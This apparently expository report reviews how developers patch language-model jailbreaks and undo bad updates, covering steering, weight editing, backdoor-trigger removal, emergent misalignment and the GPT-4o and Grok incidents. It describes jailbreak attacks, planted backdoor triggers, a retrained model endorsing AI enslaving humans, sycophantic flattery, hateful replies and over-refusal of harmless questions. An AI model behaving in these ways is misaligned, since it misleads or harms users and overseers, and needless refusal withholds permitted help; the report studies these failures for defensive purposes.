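AdaSteer slightly improved Llama 8B's score on harmless questions in its inventors' test but lowered it by 31.8 points in PatchBench. The choice of questions probably accounts for part of the difference. But Canesse and colleagues also refitted every method with their own data and settings, and they warn that these methods are sensitive to such choices. Their results don't show how much of the difference comes from the questions and how much from the refitting.

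The scores also depend on which harmless questions the test includes. The language model Mistral Large wrote the neighbours for the main test. When Canesse and colleagues had GPT-4o write a new set, the average ranking of the methods stayed the same, but the preservation score for conditional steering on Llama 8B dropped from 70.8 to 60.6. The test also judges the repair of each failure on only ten harmless neighbours, so a patch that wrongly refused one nearby question in twenty would still pass all ten about 60% of the time.

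The four models in the main test are small, with 3 to 8 billion weights. Canesse and colleagues also tested Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, and again found that the methods with the highest correction had the lowest preservation. But the methods ranked differently. Unconditional steering had the worst preservation score on all four small models, but on Scout it scored 94.5, while AlphaSteer came last with 74.8. AlphaSteer corrected more than unconditional steering did, 79.7 against 62.5. A developer could not have used the results on the small models to choose a method for the large one.

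These patches were also broader than a repair for one reported jailbreak. For conditional steering, Canesse and colleagues trained one gate per model on 1,500 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts, then tested it around all 50 failures. They also fitted one version of each of the other methods per model. A patch trained only on the scattered-program trick might affect fewer harmless questions, or it might miss more variants. PatchBench contains suitable failures for testing this, but the published results don't include such a test.

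### Adding a second patch

Canesse and colleagues never installed one patch on top of another, and they list interference between patches as a problem for future work. A developer who patches every new jailbreak will soon face this problem.

Arif and colleagues describe their learned-prefix patches as "composable", but their own experiments on Llama 2 give little support for this. In these experiments, a prefix trained only against toxic language left 43% of prompts with a toxic answer, compared with 12.5% in their main test. They then trained the same prefix further, first against gender bias and then to refuse harmful requests. The resulting model refused 94% of harmful requests but gave toxic answers to 85% of the toxicity prompts, even though the later training included some of the earlier examples.

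Arif and colleagues also tried freezing each finished prefix, training the next one on top of it and attaching all three. The model then refused every harmful request, but the toxic share rose to 93%. A kernel developer can put two unrelated length checks into one cumulative patch and expect both to keep working. The closest equivalent for prefixes is to average the numbers in separately trained ones. When Arif and colleagues averaged all three, the model refused 8% of harmful requests, compared with 10% without a patch.

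## Changing the weights: targeted edits and narrow retraining

The software has to apply a prefix or a steering vector to each request, whereas a change to the weights becomes part of the model. A developer can calculate the new weights directly, which is called weight editing, or train the model a little more on examples of the failure. Weight editing grew out of research on how models store facts, and its mathematics shows exactly how a change meant for one input affects others.

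### A layer as a store of facts

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a model stores a fact such as the location of Seattle's Space Needle. They ran GPT-2 XL, an early model with 1.5 billion weights, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. They then repeated each run with random noise added to the numbers representing the subject's name, which tended to make the model lose the answer. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one original activation to see how far the right answer recovered. Across 1,000 facts, restoring an activation in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name did much to recover the right answer.

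Meng and colleagues concluded that a middle layer works like a lookup table. A matrix in the layer, *W*, receives a list of numbers *k*, the key, which represents the subject. It outputs *Wk*, the value, which carries what the model has learned about that subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they take its key *k*∗ and search for a value *v*∗ that makes the model answer "Paris". They then replace *W* with

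*W*′ = *W* + (*v*∗ − *Wk*∗)(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ / (*k*∗ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*∗).

This is ROME, short for rank-one model editing. "Rank-one" means the added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row. *C*, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia, summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying *W*′ by *k*∗ gives exactly *v*∗, so the layer now returns the new value for the Space Needle.

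For any other key *k*, the output changes by

(*v*∗ − *Wk*∗) × (*k*∗ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*∗ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*∗).

The edit therefore adds the same change to every other key's value, multiplied by a fraction that depends on the key. Suppose keys had only two numbers and *C* were the identity matrix, which drops out of the formula. Let *k*∗ be (1, 0), and let the edit change its value from (3, 1) to (5, 1), an increase of (2, 0). For an unrelated key (0.6, 0.8), the fraction is 0.6, so its value moves by (1.2, 0). Only keys at right angles to *k*∗, such as (0, 1), keep exactly the same values.

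A realistic *C* reduces the damage to common keys. If the sample of text contained (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each and (0.6, 0.8) nine times, that last key would receive about 9% of the change instead of 60%. But the key (0.6, −0.8), which is missing from the sample, would go from 60% to 111%, because the formula minimizes the total disturbance to the sampled keys only. A pharmacist's question about nerve-agent antidotes is more likely to resemble the missing key than the common one.

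Real keys have thousands of numbers, so they have much more room to point in different directions, and a single ROME edit has fairly few side effects. Meng and colleagues tested each edit on neighbouring facts, meaning other subjects that shared the old answer. GPT-2 XL gave the right answer a higher probability than the newly inserted one for 78.1% of these before editing and 75.4% after. Ordinary training of one layer on the same new fact lowered this to 40.4%. When they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, two other editing methods also changed the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, to medicine, but ROME did not. However, the ROME-edited model also wrote that Curie invented the first vaccine.

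### Protecting a list of keys

ROME only limits the average disturbance to ordinary keys. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, aimed to remove it altogether for a chosen list of keys, using the null-space idea that AlphaSteer later applied to activations. They stack the keys they want to protect into a matrix *K*₀ and compute a second matrix *P* for which *PK*₀ = 0. They then allow only changes of the form Δ*P*, so that

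(*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀.

The layer's output for every listed key is the same after the edit as before, however large Δ is.

In the two-number example, protecting (0, 1) gives a *P* that keeps the first number of any key and discards the second, so no edit can affect (0, 1). The key (0.6, 0.8) is not on the list, so it still receives 60% of the change. Adding it to the list would protect it too, but the two protected keys would then cover every direction in the plane, so *P* would be zero and no edit would be possible.

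The same conflict arises in practice. Fang and colleagues drew their list from 100,000 randomly chosen facts in Wikipedia. As in AlphaSteer, they treat the least-used directions (here, those with an eigenvalue below 0.01) as empty, so the protection is only approximate.

The guarantee covers only the keys on the list. A key depends on the words before the subject's name as well as on the name, so Meng and colleagues average each key over a set of random openings. A protected fact can therefore produce a slightly different key when someone mentions it in a new context.

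Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, in batches of 100. The neighbouring-facts score fell from 89.5% to 67.9% with AlphaEdit, to 51.6% with MEMIT, which spreads edits over several layers, and to 49.4% with ROME. The test checks which of two answers the model gives the higher probability, so random guessing would score 50%. AlphaEdit did much better than the other two methods, but its score still fell by more than a fifth.

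### Thousands of edits

By 2024, researchers had found that repeated ROME and MEMIT edits gradually degrade a model and then make it collapse. AlphaEdit was a response to this problem, and its original tests went up to 3,000 edits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed most of the original results and extended the tests to 10,000 edits.

Suresh and Hariharan made at least 5,000 edits to each of four models. At 5,000 edits, all four preferred the new answer to the old one only about half the time, but GPT-J was back at 97.8% by 10,000. The researchers cannot explain the recovery and suspect it may come from the evaluation. Llama 3 8B also lost general ability, with its MMLU score falling from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1.

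The edits also changed what Llama 3 8B refused. Suresh and Hariharan tested it on XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming. Its score held steady until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply, although the edits concerned ordinary facts unrelated to safety.

A developer who made one edit a day would need more than 13 years to reach 5,000, so this limit may not matter much for jailbreaks. The model's design could matter sooner. After 2,000 AlphaEdit edits, Qwen 2.5 3B ranked the new answer above the old one in 99.8% of cases, compared with 45% for Gemma 2 2B and 49% for Phi-3. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Gemma 2 fails because it rescales the output of the edited part of the layer before passing it on, a step that AlphaEdit's calculation leaves out. If they are right, a developer would have to check that the calculation fits a new model's design before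 using AlphaEdit on it.

Even at 2,000 edits, the models that passed 99% of the edit tests also wrote incoherent text when Suresh and Hariharan let them answer freely. A fault in the published code for generating text caused part of the problem, but the problem persisted after they worked around the fault, and they could not determine whether the editing was responsible.

### Why reported success rates were too high

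An edited model can pass an editing test and still write nonsense, because many of these tests don't have the model generate text on its own. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers, then put the same questions to the edited model as a user would. The average success rate on Llama 2 7B was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. Rates ranged from 1.2% for the worst method to 61.1% for the best, with ROME at 58.5% and MEMIT at 55.2%.

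Yang and colleagues traced the gap to how earlier researchers had tested. In teacher forcing, the tester feeds the model the correct answer so far and checks only whether it predicts the next word, so an early mistake cannot affect later predictions. The tester also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer, which inflated the scores more than teacher forcing did. When Yang and colleagues let Llama 3 8B generate text until it stopped on its own, ROME's success rate fell from 95.4% to 47.8%. One edited model gave the right date for April Fools' Day and then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

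Single edits had little effect on unrelated questions in these tests. But after 1,000 edits made one at a time, models edited with ROME or MEMIT answered almost no questions correctly, whether about edited facts or unrelated ones. Ordinary training on each new fact kept 40.5% of the corrections but destroyed most of the unrelated knowledge.

MEMIT did best when Yang and colleagues applied all the edits in a single batch, much as kernel developers prefer one cumulative patch to several separate ones. Even then, it got fewer than 30% of 1,000 edits right. In a smaller trial with five batches of 20 edits, each new batch damaged the corrections from earlier batches.

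*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) adds that the standard tests contain no negative examples, questions to which the new answer would be wrong. An edit that makes the model say "Paris" whenever the Space Needle comes up would pass every ordinary test and fail only when someone asks which city the Space Needle is not in. The paper's own tests, based on negation and fact-checking, showed that even the best editing methods often succeed through such shortcuts. A safety patch that makes the model refuse whenever nerve agents come up relies on the same kind of shortcut.

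### Edits aimed at jailbreaks

ROME needs a subject to look up, such as the Space Needle. A jailbreak prompt may run to several paragraphs without containing one, so in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed a method called DINM instead of trying ROME or MEMIT.

DINM starts from one jailbreak prompt with an unsafe answer and a safe one. It compares the activations the two answers produce in each layer and picks the layer where they differ most. It then trains a single matrix in that layer for a few steps, making the safe answer more probable while penalising any change in the response to an ordinary question. This is a very short retraining, whereas ROME calculates its edit. DINM also adds to every request a fixed instruction to give the right answer if the request is reasonable.

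Wang and colleagues tested DINM on combinations of 540 harmful questions and 48 attack prompts. Across four kinds of unseen test, the average share of safe answers rose from 47.3% to 96.8% on Mistral 7B and from 43.5% to 86.7% on Llama 2 7B. These are large gains from one example, but the weight change accounts for only part of them. They also ran each half of the method alone, and the next table gives the results for Mistral. The first column shows safe answers when both the question and the attack were new.

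| Version | Safe answers (%) | Knowledge questions (%) | Summarisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | 48.7 | 51.2 | 16.4 |
| Weight change only | 60.6 | 50.6 | 17.6 |
| Instruction only | 74.8 | 40.8 | 13.3 |
| Both | 93.6 | 47.5 | 13.0 |

The instruction alone stopped more of these attacks than the weight change alone, but it also seems to have caused most of the loss in performance. The weight change alone barely reduced performance on either task, but about two in five attacks still succeeded. The pattern was similar on Llama 2, with smaller losses.

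The patched models also refused some harmless questions. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, they usually responded with an apology and a statement that they had no opinions. DINM made the models repeat themselves too, a problem Wang and colleagues leave to future work.

*Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch* (Ouyang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) chooses the layer differently. Successful jailbreaks often get the model to begin its answer with a word such as "Sure". The paper's method, Layer-AdvPatcher, converts the activations at each layer into word probabilities to find the layers that favour such words when the prompt is harmful. It trains the layer that favours them most to produce harmful answers and collects a varied set of those answers. It then returns to the original model and trains that layer and an adjacent one to make the collected answers less likely.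 A penalty for changing the model's behaviour on ordinary text is meant to limit side effects.

The side effects were indeed small. Mistral 7B's average MMLU score rose from 49.3% to 49.7%, and its helpfulness rating barely changed. The protection is less evident. The next table shows how harmful a language model rated the answers, and the last column gives the share of attempts that counted as successful attacks.

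| Test on Mistral 7B | Harmfulness, before → after | Attack success, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests (AdvBench) | 3.14 → 2.43 | 6% → 8% |
| Plain harmful requests (HEx-PHI) | 3.00 → 2.59 | 17% → 24% |
| GCG jailbreak | 3.88 → 3.22 | 41% → 59% |
| PAIR jailbreak | 4.42 → 3.65 | 63% → 75% |
| DeepInception jailbreak | 4.22 → 4.26 | 100% → 98% |

Ouyang and colleagues say the method reduces both harmfulness and attack success, but on Mistral attack success rose in four of the five tests. Perhaps the patched model complied more often but gave less useful help when it did. On Llama 2, attack success fell slightly for GCG and PAIR but rose from 62% to 70% for DeepInception. A developer who checked only the harmfulness scores and MMLU would have shipped this patch without seeing these increases.

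### Retraining from one user's report

Wang and colleagues compared DINM with two standard ways of retraining a whole model on safe answers. Both made Mistral much safer, but its score on knowledge questions fell from 51.2% to 10.3% with one and 6.1% with the other. Llama 2 lost no more than about five points with either. The damage from retraining evidently depends a great deal on the model, so a developer cannot predict it from results on a different one.

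Much of the risk lies in what the training examples leave out. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which someone has slipped poisoned examples into a model's training data to create a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches off the model's refusals. A user then reports one prompt that got an unsafe answer. In the paper's example, the prompt asks how to hunt endangered jaguars and begins with the trigger, "current year: 2026". If the developer only trains the model to refuse questions about jaguars, the trigger will still make it answer any other forbidden request.

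Patcher first looks for the trigger. For each token in the prompt, it calculates how strongly a small change in the numbers representing that token would affect the probability of the unsafe answer. It then splits the tokens into a high group and a low group and treats the high group as the trigger. Between 81% and 91% of the tokens it picked out belonged to the trigger.

To repair the model, Gao and colleagues insert the suspected trigger into copies of 150 harmful requests, then train the model to refuse each request with and without the trigger. Two further terms in the training objective, the anchors, penalise changes in the model's output probabilities, one on 150 harmless prompts and the other on the harmful requests without the trigger. Gao and colleagues also remove these parts in turn. The next table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with one type of backdoor, with film review classification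 as the unrelated task.

| Training | Attack success | Accuracy on film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 95% |
| Without the triggered requests | 96% | 92% |
| Without the anchors | 1% | 49% |
| Anchoring the weights instead of the outputs | 2% | 49% |
| Full method | 0% | 93% |

Training on plain harmful requests had no effect on the backdoor. Training without the anchors removed it, but the model could then only guess whether a review was positive or negative. Keeping the weights close to their old values did not work as a replacement for keeping the outputs close, which suggests that a patch should not be judged by how little it changes the weights. ROME, tested in the same comparison, left attack success at 92%.

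The paper also proves a bound on the side effects. If the penalty on harmless prompts ends up at *ε* or less, and every answer has at least *m* tokens, then the average shift in the model's next-token probabilities is at most √(*ε*/(2*m*)). With *ε* = 0.02 and *m* = 10, that is about 3%. The average covers only the developer's anchor prompts, so the bound doesn't apply to the pharmacist's question unless it is one of them. Gao and colleagues measure side effects mainly as accuracy on tasks such as film reviews, grammar and school mathematics, none of which would reveal a new refusal of a medical question.

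Patcher also worked on a model with 32 billion weights, where it took about 23 minutes. It may work less well against ordinary jailbreaks than against planted triggers. A planted trigger is a short string with an outsized influence on the answer, whereas the scattered-program trick depends on how the whole prompt is arranged. Gao and colleagues also assume that refusing is always the right response to a harmful request, and acknowledge that in some fields whether a request is harmful depends on the context.

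### A narrow lesson that spread

Apart from that 32-billion-weight test, all the results above on edits and retraining come from models with 8 billion weights or fewer. These studies did not test whether a frontier model would collapse after thousands of edits, or lose its general knowledge after brief training to refuse. One side effect of narrow retraining, however, first appeared in a large commercial model.

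Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes and did not mention them. The trained model wrote insecure code, but it also began to give disturbing answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected open-ended questions and about 6% of the time on a broader set fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave almost none.

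Two control models did not change in this way. One was trained on secure answers to similar requests, and the other on the same insecure code, but with the user asking for it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change, which seems to depend on the kind of assistant the examples portray, one that would give flawed code to an unsuspecting user. The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, so replaying old jailbreaks would not have exposed the problem. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained the model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. The misaligned answers then appeared almost exclusively with the trigger, so tests without it would have found almost none of them.

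OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes an explanation based on a pattern in the model's activations. This pattern, which the paper associates with a toxic persona, became stronger after the harmful training. Steering the model towards it produced misaligned answers, and steering away from it reduced them. Further training on only a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

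Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as half a billion weights, using bad medical advice among other training data. In one experiment they trained only a single rank-one addition to the weights, a matrix of the same form as ROME's. ROME can use such a matrix to change where a model says the Space Needle is while leaving most of what it says about Seattle unchanged. A matrix of the same form, trained with a different objective, can change how a model answers questions on almost any subject.

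A developer who patches a jailbreak trains the model on refusals, not sabotage, so there is no particular reason to expect this outcome from a safety patch. The studies of ROME and AlphaEdit did not test for it. But the experiment shows that training on a narrow task can change behaviour outside that task.

Narrow training can also generalise too little. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes attempts to reduce older Claude models' misbehaviour in a test built from fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training the models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which looks much less like the test, cut the misbehaviour to about zero. A developer who generates a thousand variants of a reported jailbreak, trains on most of them and tests on the rest should therefore expect a good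 score, and needs attacks from another source to find out whether the model has become harder to jailbreak.

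## Three live updates that were withdrawn: CrowdStrike, GPT-4o and Grok

A bad change to a live system affects its users, whereas researchers who ruin a small model with a bad edit can reload the original and carry on. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers with a data file. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people, and in July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler on the social network X. All three companies withdrew the change and published an explanation. None of the changes was a jailbreak repair, so the incidents can't be used to estimate how often such repairs go wrong. But they are evidence of how a fast change gets past a company's checks and how much the company can recover by undoing it.

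### CrowdStrike: the missing twenty-first value

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of attack, and part of it runs in the Windows kernel. New code goes through automated and manual tests, then to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, and customers can choose to stay one or two releases behind. CrowdStrike sends detection rules separately, as data files that the code reads, so that it can respond quickly to new attacks. It did not release these rules gradually, and customers had less control over when they arrived. In its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike promised to release the rules in stages and give customers more control over their timing.

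The fault dated from February 2024, when CrowdStrike released code that introduced a new type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse the way Windows programs pass messages to each other. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition of this rule type listed 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months, because every rule of this type had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, one of which had a specific condition in that field. The software read past the end of its list of 20 values, hit an invalid memory address, and crashed Windows.

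Several checks could have caught the mismatch. The release tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in field 21. In March the rule type passed a stress test, and four rules then ran on customers' machines without trouble. A program called the Content Validator checked the new rules before release, but it also assumed 21 values, so it passed them. CrowdStrike did not test the new rules in the software that would read them, partly because the earlier rules had worked. Someone could also have found the mismatch by counting the fields in the definition and in the code.

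CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and reverted it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file had affected 8.5 million machines, less than one per cent of all Windows computers.

The reversal protected every machine that came online later. It helped a machine that crashed each time it started only if the machine stayed up long enough to download the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart, preferably on a wired connection, which reaches the internet sooner than Wi-Fi. If the machine crashed again, someone had to repair it by hand, and an encrypted disk could require a recovery key. Administrators of virtual machines in the cloud could detach the disk, attach it to a healthy machine, delete the faulty file and put the disk back.

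CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. By 29 July about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were online, which is close to a full recovery because the number normally varies by about 1% from week to week. The faulty file had been distributed for 78 minutes, and recovery took ten days. Livepatch can return to old code while the kernel keeps running, but CrowdStrike's rollback needed a working machine, and the update had crashed the machines that needed it.

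The main code fix, like the name-length check in the kernel example, makes the software confirm that the list is long enough before reading a value. CrowdStrike also changed its build tools to check the number of fields in every rule type. It describes the failure as "now incapable of recurring", which is believable because the check doesn't depend on anyone choosing the right test case.

The company also adopted staged rollout for its rules, so that a change goes to a small group first and then more widely if nothing goes wrong. A few crashed computers in the first group would have been enough to stop this update.

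### GPT-4o: an update that users liked

OpenAI's April 2025 update changed GPT-4o's weights. In one stage of training, the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined several intended improvements, including better use of memory and more recent data. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

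Besides flattering users, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly ChatGPT users.

Before launching the GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users. It also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of users given the new version with those of everyone else, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance but had not turned any of that research into a launch test, so it had to weigh a few testers' unease against good scores and favourable user reactions when it decided to launch.

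The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model on ratings of this kind. A model that has learned to please people should do well in such a trial.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Staff changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the old model, which took about a day. The faulty weights were therefore in use for four to five days.

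OpenAI had kept the previous version, so it could restore it in full. But this also removed the update's intended improvements, because nobody can take a single training change out of finished weights. The old version was not known to be free of flattery either. OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time before the update, and it kept testing new fixes after the rollback. Restoring the old model also did not help anyone who had already acted on the new one's advice.

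OpenAI then changed its release process. It said it would treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was an indirect measure or a tester's judgement. It also promised to test for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try updates early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future, along with their known limitations.

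### Grok: a few lines of old instructions

Grok has an account on X that replies publicly to anyone who tags it. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated some of the code that feeds this account. The update inadvertently added deprecated instructions to the model's input, according to the explanation quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The model's weights did not change. During the 16 hours that the instructions were active, Grok posted antisemitic tropes. It also praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", The Decoder reports.

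xAI says that it normally tests both the model and the complete account, including the system prompt, before it releases a change. It doesn't say whether this code update went through those tests. Staff noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and shut off the account's replies that afternoon. Users could still talk to Grok in private, KEYT reports, because the instructions affected only the public account.

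To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. The results pointed to three lines, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces on his blog. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two were instructions to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, instead of answering responsibly or refusing.

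The first line might have worried a reviewer. The other two look like ordinary advice on writing for social media, and a reviewer would have seen the danger in them only by imagining Grok matching the tone of a thread full of extremists.

xAI's explanation may also be incomplete. Over the 4 July weekend, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, the company had added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI removed that line too on the night of 8 July, as The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* found from public logs. The company's explanation blames only the deprecated instructions and includes no results from the ablations, so outsiders can't tell whether the newer line contributed.

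Deleting the lines removed the cause, but the posts had already become the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI's new model, Grok 4, had no surname, so when someone asked for one it searched the web, where it could find the meme. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's statement that it adjusted the prompts again to deal with this. Disabling a kernel live patch can likewise leave changed data in memory, but in that case a programmer can write code to clean it up.

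The Decoder describes the rollback of Grok's instructions as temporary and says that by 11 July Grok had new ones, which told it to act more independently.

### Size, predictability and ease of reversal

| | CrowdStrike | GPT-4o | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | two rules in a data file | the model's weights | a few lines of instructions |
| Time in use | 78 minutes | four to five days | 16 hours |
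| Could a reviewer have foreseen the effect? | yes, by counting fields | not from the weights | perhaps the direction, hardly the extent |
| Going back | file reverted in 78 minutes, nearly all machines back in ten days | about 24 hours | replies stopped the same day, lines then deleted |

The size of the change was a poor guide to the damage it caused. A developer might well treat a new system prompt as a minor edit and test it less thoroughly than new weights. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that a prompt change can alter a model's behaviour quickly without a full update. That makes prompt changes attractive, but it is also why Grok's instructions could do so much harm.

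CrowdStrike's change was small and its effect was entirely predictable from the code. Once engineers had found the mismatch, they could explain every crash and rule out a repeat. xAI could name three lines and show by experiment that they mattered, but it could not list the threads in which similar lines would cause trouble. OpenAI had even less evidence about the cause, because testing the effect of one component of training means retraining the model without it. It could add a test for flattery, but it conceded that its tests would not catch everything.

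The faults also differed in how easy they were to notice. CrowdStrike's update crashed computers, which was obvious. OpenAI had tried its GPT-4o update on a small group before releasing it to everyone, but this didn't help, because a staged rollout catches only what somebody is measuring. A jailbreak patch that refuses too much would probably be closer to the GPT-4o case. A pharmacist who is refused an answer about atropine may just look up the dose elsewhere, and the developer's logs would show his question as a blocked request, just like the requests the patch was meant to block.

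Withdrawing an update should usually be easier for a chatbot company than it was for CrowdStrike, because the model runs on the company's own servers and the company can still load the old model if the new one gives bad answers. This advantage disappears when customers run the model on their own machines, as do those of the vendor for whom Arif and colleagues designed their learned prefix.

These three companies could withdraw their updates because the previous versions were good enough. But if a developer finds that last week's jailbreak patch blocks pharmacists, restoring the previous version reopens the jailbreak, possibly after the technique has become public. Until a better patch is ready, the developer has to choose between two faulty versions.

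### Two reversals at Anthropic in 2026

Three separate changes made Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, worse in the spring of 2026. One was a line in its system prompt to make Claude less wordy. It limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 words. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing found no regressions, and the company shipped the line on 16 April.

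Users had been complaining about the tool since early March. Another of the three changes had lowered the default amount of reasoning, and a bug in the third kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. Each change affected different users at different times, so the reports looked like a general decline. Anthropic at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not initially reproduce the problems. Staff later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the word limits on 20 April.

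xAI had used ablations to explain a public failure. Anthropic said it would now use them routinely, and run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. If a change might make the model less capable, Anthropic would also release it gradually and allow time for problems to appear. A developer who patches one jailbreak after another will often have several recent changes in place at once, and will need some such method to work out which patch is refusing the pharmacist.

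There seems to be no public case from 2026 of a developer withdrawing a jailbreak repair. Anthropic undid much of its June patch when it let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities, but that was a policy change in a new release. The nearest case is a safeguard that Anthropic built into Fable 5 at its June launch. It limited the model's help with developing advanced language models, and users could not see when it applied. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible.

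Willison reproduces Anthropic's reasons for hiding the restriction. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower, so Anthropic could ship it quickly with very few false positives. The restriction stayed in place, but flagged requests would now go openly to Claude Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. Anthropic warned Fortune that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

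The invisible safeguard appeared to have smaller side effects than the visible version, but only Anthropic could check. Public reactions helped OpenAI recognise its mistake within days, and anyone could read Grok's replies. A researcher who got a poor answer from Fable 5 could not tell whether a classifier had misfired or the model had done badly, and so had nothing definite to report. The visible version may block more harmless requests, but users can tell when it has blocked them and complain.

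## Repairs that come with a proof, and what the proof covers

A proof obtained before release would not depend on what testers chose to measure or what users happened to notice, as the discovery of GPT-4o's flattery did. In provable repair, researchers change a neural network so that the new version is guaranteed to meet a stated requirement. They have mostly repaired networks that label photographs or advise pilots, which are much simpler than a chatbot. But this work shows what kind of requirement a network can be proved to meet, and how little of the network's other behaviour the proof may cover.

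### The smallest repair that works

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) explains its method using networks built from ReLU units. ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. A unit is active when its input is positive.

Changing a weight in such a network changes how much the active units contribute to the output, and it may also switch other units on or off. This switching makes an exact repair of even one layer infeasible for networks of realistic size. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore use two copies of the network. One keeps the old weights and only determines which units are active. The other computes the output, and the repair changes its weights.

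When the active units are fixed, the output for a given input is linear in the weights of any one layer, so doubling a change to those weights doubles its effect. Each requirement becomes a linear inequality, and finding the smallest change becomes a linear program, which existing software can solve efficiently. The software either finds the smallest repair to that layer or proves that no change to the layer meets all the requirements.

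Take a tiny network with two units:

*f*(*x*) = *a*·ReLU(*x*) + *b*·ReLU(1 − *x*), with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.

It gives *f*(1) = 1 and *f*(2) = 2. Suppose a safety rule requires *f*(2) ≤ 1. At *x* = 2 the second unit is inactive, so *f*(2) = 2*a*, and *a* must be at most 0.5. The smallest repair lowers *a* from 1 to 0.5. This provably satisfies the rule, but since *f*(1) = *a*, it also halves *f*(1), which was fine before.

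If the developer adds *f*(1) = 1 as a second requirement, the linear program has no solution. The second unit contributes nothing at *x* = 1 either, so *a* must equal 1, which contradicts *a* ≤ 0.5. Knowing that no solution exists is useful because a failed attempt at ordinary retraining doesn't show whether a repair is impossible or the developer merely chose the wrong settings.

Repairing a different layer may still work. If the developer instead changes the numbers inside the first unit, so that it computes ReLU(*wx* + *d*), the smallest repair that meets both requirements is *w* = 0 and *d* = 1. However, the old copy still decides when the unit is active, so the output is 0 up to *x* = 0 and then jumps to 1. At *x* = 0.01, the repair changes the output from 0.01 to 1.

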